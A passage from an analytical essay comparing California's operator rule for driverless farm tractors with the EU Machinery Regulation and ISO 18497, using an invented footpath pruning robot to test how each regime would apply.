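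The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board sided with Cal/OSHA on 16 June 2022. In its decision, the board called new rules premature and the existing rule unambiguous, and told its staff to follow the trial. The vote was four to three, according to *FWEDA* (2022), an article about an equipment dealers' association that had supported the petition. The transcript of the board's *Public Meeting and Business Meeting* (2022) shows that the board had two members each for labour and management, and one each for occupational health, occupational safety and the public.

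### The empty field

In 2022, Berg wrote that any employer running a self-driving tractor without an operator at the controls was breaking the rule unless it had a variance. Cal/OSHA softened this position in an August 2024 memo that allowed driverless farm vehicles to work as long as no workers were in the zone of danger. Agri-Pulse describes this condition as essentially limiting them to empty fields.

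Angela Godwin, a county agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that, as she understands the reasoning, a field without employees is not a "place of employment", so Cal/OSHA has no jurisdiction there. The agency has not confirmed her reading. If she is right, "empty" means empty of workers. A walker on a public path through a vineyard would not make it a workplace, so the operator rule would not protect the walker from a driverless machine.

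The memo did not satisfy growers. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau said in Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* that the memo had brought some clarity, but that many kinds of farm work need people nearby. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* objected to Cal/OSHA's proposed limits, noting that commercial models run at 8 to 12 miles an hour and that farms in other states use machines far beyond those limits.

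In November 2024, the board ordered its staff to convene an advisory committee and plan how to collect data. In *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting*, Neidhardt (2025) invited growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators to the first of three meetings in March 2025. According to Agri-Pulse, the committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors in California or abroad, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors.

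The board's staff then set out four options:

| Option | What it would allow | Consequence for a pruning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Light machines only | Light, slow, low-powered machines near people | The robot might qualify, although low weight does not make a chain safer |
| Supervised testing | Tests with a safety driver or a nearby observer | Someone has to stay close while the robot is under test |
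| Approval of each machine | Commercial use after Cal/OSHA's review, with reports of accidents and near misses | The agency has to judge the saw and the person detection |
| No new rule | Empty fields, or work under a variance | The robot works alone |

The consequences in the last column are my reading of the options. Weight, power and speed are reasonable measures of how badly a machine could crush someone, but not of how badly it could cut them or harm them with ultraviolet light. The six Saga robots now treating vines at night near Hopland carry ultraviolet lamps, but each weighs about 900 pounds (410 kg), a tenth as much as a tractor with a sprayer.

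*California Advocacy* (2025), from the manufacturers' association AEM, says the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board signalled a "reset" after seeing the committee's draft. By the end of August 2026 the board had published no formal notice of new rules. Monarch had laid off 97 workers in November 2025, so the board had also lost the company whose trial it was supposed to follow. The board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* lists an online stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026, but the sections to be revised are still undetermined.

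### Growers and farmworkers' representatives

Growers and manufacturers argue that the operator rule keeps workers in danger, because a person who isn't on the tractor can't die in a rollover or breathe in the pesticide it sprays. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables, told the board that autonomous tractors had reduced back-breaking work and that his staff loved them. Little called the situation "absurd" because similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides, where the farm rule does not apply.

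They also consider the legal alternatives too slow. Only Monarch had obtained a variance by late 2025. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, said young companies that raise money every 18 months could not wait a year or more for a permit. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers doubted that Cal/OSHA could handle hundreds of applications. He wanted the state to let farms use the machines temporarily while it collected data.

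Farmworkers' representatives focus on the people who would be near the machine. At the 2022 hearing, board member David Harrison, a construction union official, criticised the choice of two trial farms without union representation. Workers there "are the least inclined to stand up and speak" about a serious hazard, he said, according to Agri-Pulse. The board's chair, David Thomas, made a similar point about workers whose employers can fire them at whim.

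This objection also weakens Monarch's proposed test. The tractor would advance to the next stage only if nobody had a close call, but a worker who jumps out of its way may not report it for fear of losing their job. John Shutske, an engineering professor who advised the committee, and other experts called for machines that record near misses automatically. That would help, although a machine can easily fail to record a near miss with a person its sensors never detected.

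Labour groups also asked what would happen if a tractor lost its connection, a sensor broke, hackers took control or the operator needed the toilet. Agri-Pulse reports that at one hearing they asked what would happen if eight tractors stopped at once for unknown reasons. Hundreds of Waymo cars later had a similar problem in San Francisco. Despite the article's headline about "fear mongering", these are ordinary questions for a hazard analysis, and a manufacturer should be able to answer them. Some labour advocates have also warned about job losses, a legitimate concern that evidence about safety cannot settle.

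Both sides agree that they need more data but disagree about how to get it. According to Miiller, quoted in The Mendocino Voice, unions want data from Californian farms, and "that data cannot be collected under existing law". The UFW Foundation and the CRLA Foundation, which represented workers on the committee, did not answer the outlet's questions about this.

Miiller is right that the rule blocks the most useful evidence, which would come from months of ordinary unsupervised work around people, but he overstates the obstacle. The law allows variances, and even with an operator on board, a company can record how often the software would have failed to stop for someone. Cal/OSHA could also ask employers to state in every accident report whether the machine was driving itself. It is harder to decide who should be near the machine during the first unsupervised trials, and whether they can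 refuse.

### The European Union's supervisor

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets requirements for the design of machinery. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

The EU's regulation covers almost anything with a drive system and moving parts that serves a specific purpose, so it would cover the footpath robot. It excludes farm and forestry tractors that fall under a separate EU law, but not machinery mounted on them. California's rule, by contrast, covers a driverless farm tractor but not a council's hedge-cutting robot.

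Annex III, which contains the mandatory safety requirements, defines *autonomous mobile machinery* as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode, in which the machine ensures all its essential safety functions within its travel and working area without permanent interaction from an operator. A *supervisor* is the person responsible for supervising such a machine. The *supervisory function* is remote and non-permanent supervision, in which the supervisor receives information and alerts through a device and can give the machine limited orders.

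The supervisor can order the machine to start, to stop, or to move to a safe position and a safe state. They may give these orders only while they can see the machine's travel and working area, directly or indirectly, and while the protective devices are working. The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

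The most important requirement is that the machine's control system perform the safety functions on its own, even when a supervisor gives an order remotely. If a council employee presses "start" while a walker is beside the saw, the robot has to keep the chain still. The manufacturer can't leave out a sensor that detects people and promise that somebody will be watching instead. This is sensible because supervisors respond slowly and the picture reaches them late.

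Annex III also requires autonomous machines to work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, to have devices that detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or both. A robot on an open path would have to rely on detection. The regulation sets no detection distance or acceptable miss rate, so the manufacturer has to derive these from a risk assessment and any standards that apply.

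Manufacturers of some machinery must involve an independent body in assessing it, including machinery whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It's less clear whether that phrase covers a detector that learned to recognise people before sale and no longer changes. One reason the European Union gives for placing a category of machinery under stricter assessment is uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technologies. By that reasoning, the footpath robot's person detector deserves an independent assessment whether or not it keeps learning.

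The regulation could also constrain a staged release. Its exemption for research machinery covers temporary use in laboratories, so it would not apply to trials on a footpath. A council that uses the robot to cut branches there is probably putting it into service, so the robot would have to comply before the first trial. A council that built the robot for its own use would count as the manufacturer and have to meet the requirements itself.

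### What ISO 18497 adds

The international standard ISO 18497 covers autonomous farm machines in more detail. Kernazitskas quotes the main principles of its 2018 edition. The machine must detect people and obstacles and stay inside its working area. Before each movement, its safety system must ensure that the hazard zone is clear of obstacles. If an obstacle appears there later, the machine must give an alarm and enter its safe state. A local or remote operator must be able to supervise the machine and to start and stop its automated work.

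The current edition, from 2024, has four parts: design principles and vocabulary, protection from obstacles, autonomous operating zones, and methods of verification. It covers agricultural field work but not forestry or public roads. It has no specific requirements for a pruning saw, so a builder could apply its principles to the footpath robot but couldn't use it to show that the saw is safe beside the public.

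The rule about an empty hazard zone can't apply literally at a hedge, because the zone always contains the branch the robot is there to cut. The builder would have to exempt plants, which brings back the danger that the robot will mistake a forearm for a branch. Entering a safe state is also difficult halfway through a cut.

Kernazitskas noted that the 2018 edition offered general principles but no specific benchmarks. This weakens Miiller's argument that the machines already meet international standards, unless the manufacturer also publishes how far away its machine detects people and how often it misses them.

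### The two regimes on the footpath

The table compares how the rules apply to the invented robot.

| Question | California's section 3441(b) | EU Regulation 2023/1230 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the robot on the council's path? | No, only farm equipment | Yes, from 20 January 2027 |
| Would it cover the robot in an orchard? | Yes, when it drives | Yes |
| Who has to be involved? | An operator at the controls | A supervisor who need not watch all the time |
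| Must the robot detect people? | The rule does not require it | Yes, unless it works in an enclosed zone |
| How many robots may one person look after? | In practice one | No number given |

In California, the same robot could face a stricter operator rule in an orchard with trained pickers than on a path full of children, because section 3441(b) would not require the council to put an operator on the path. Other laws would still apply there, including the state's general rules to protect the council's crew, and an injured walker could sue.

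Even in the orchard, the rule covers equipment only "when under its own power and in motion". If the robot parks before it cuts, someone could argue that the rule no longer applies, although its arm and chain are still moving. A pruning robot is probably most dangerous while parked, unlike a tractor, whose main danger comes from driving.

The Californian rule relies on the operator's attention and judgement in unforeseen situations. It gives no guidance on when a machine is good enough to run without an operator. Berg found 590 hours too few but did not set a number that would be enough.

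The EU regulation addresses unforeseen situations more directly, but its requirement is hard to meet. Its risk assessment covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, much like the hazard lists described earlier. Annex III also requires the machine to alert its supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention. Meeting this requirement takes a runtime monitor like those discussed above, which have not yet had a long public trial.

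The regulation gives no test for this duty. Even if a manufacturer shows that the robot raises an alert for 50 strange objects placed in a hedge, an assessor still won't know how it will respond to a different one. The duty also doesn't help if the robot mistakes a forearm for a branch, because it then won't raise an alert.

The regulation also does not specify how many robots one person may supervise. The requirement for a complete and accurate view should limit the number, but someone still has to decide whether a picture that arrives two seconds late is accurate, and whether a person watching ten robots has a complete view of any of them.

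The European Union's machinery regulation bars national governments from blocking the sale of machinery that complies with it. They can still make rules to protect people while the machinery is in use, provided that those rules do not allow it to be modified in ways that conflict with the regulation. A country could therefore require a lookout beside every pruning robot on an open path, or require the council to close the path.
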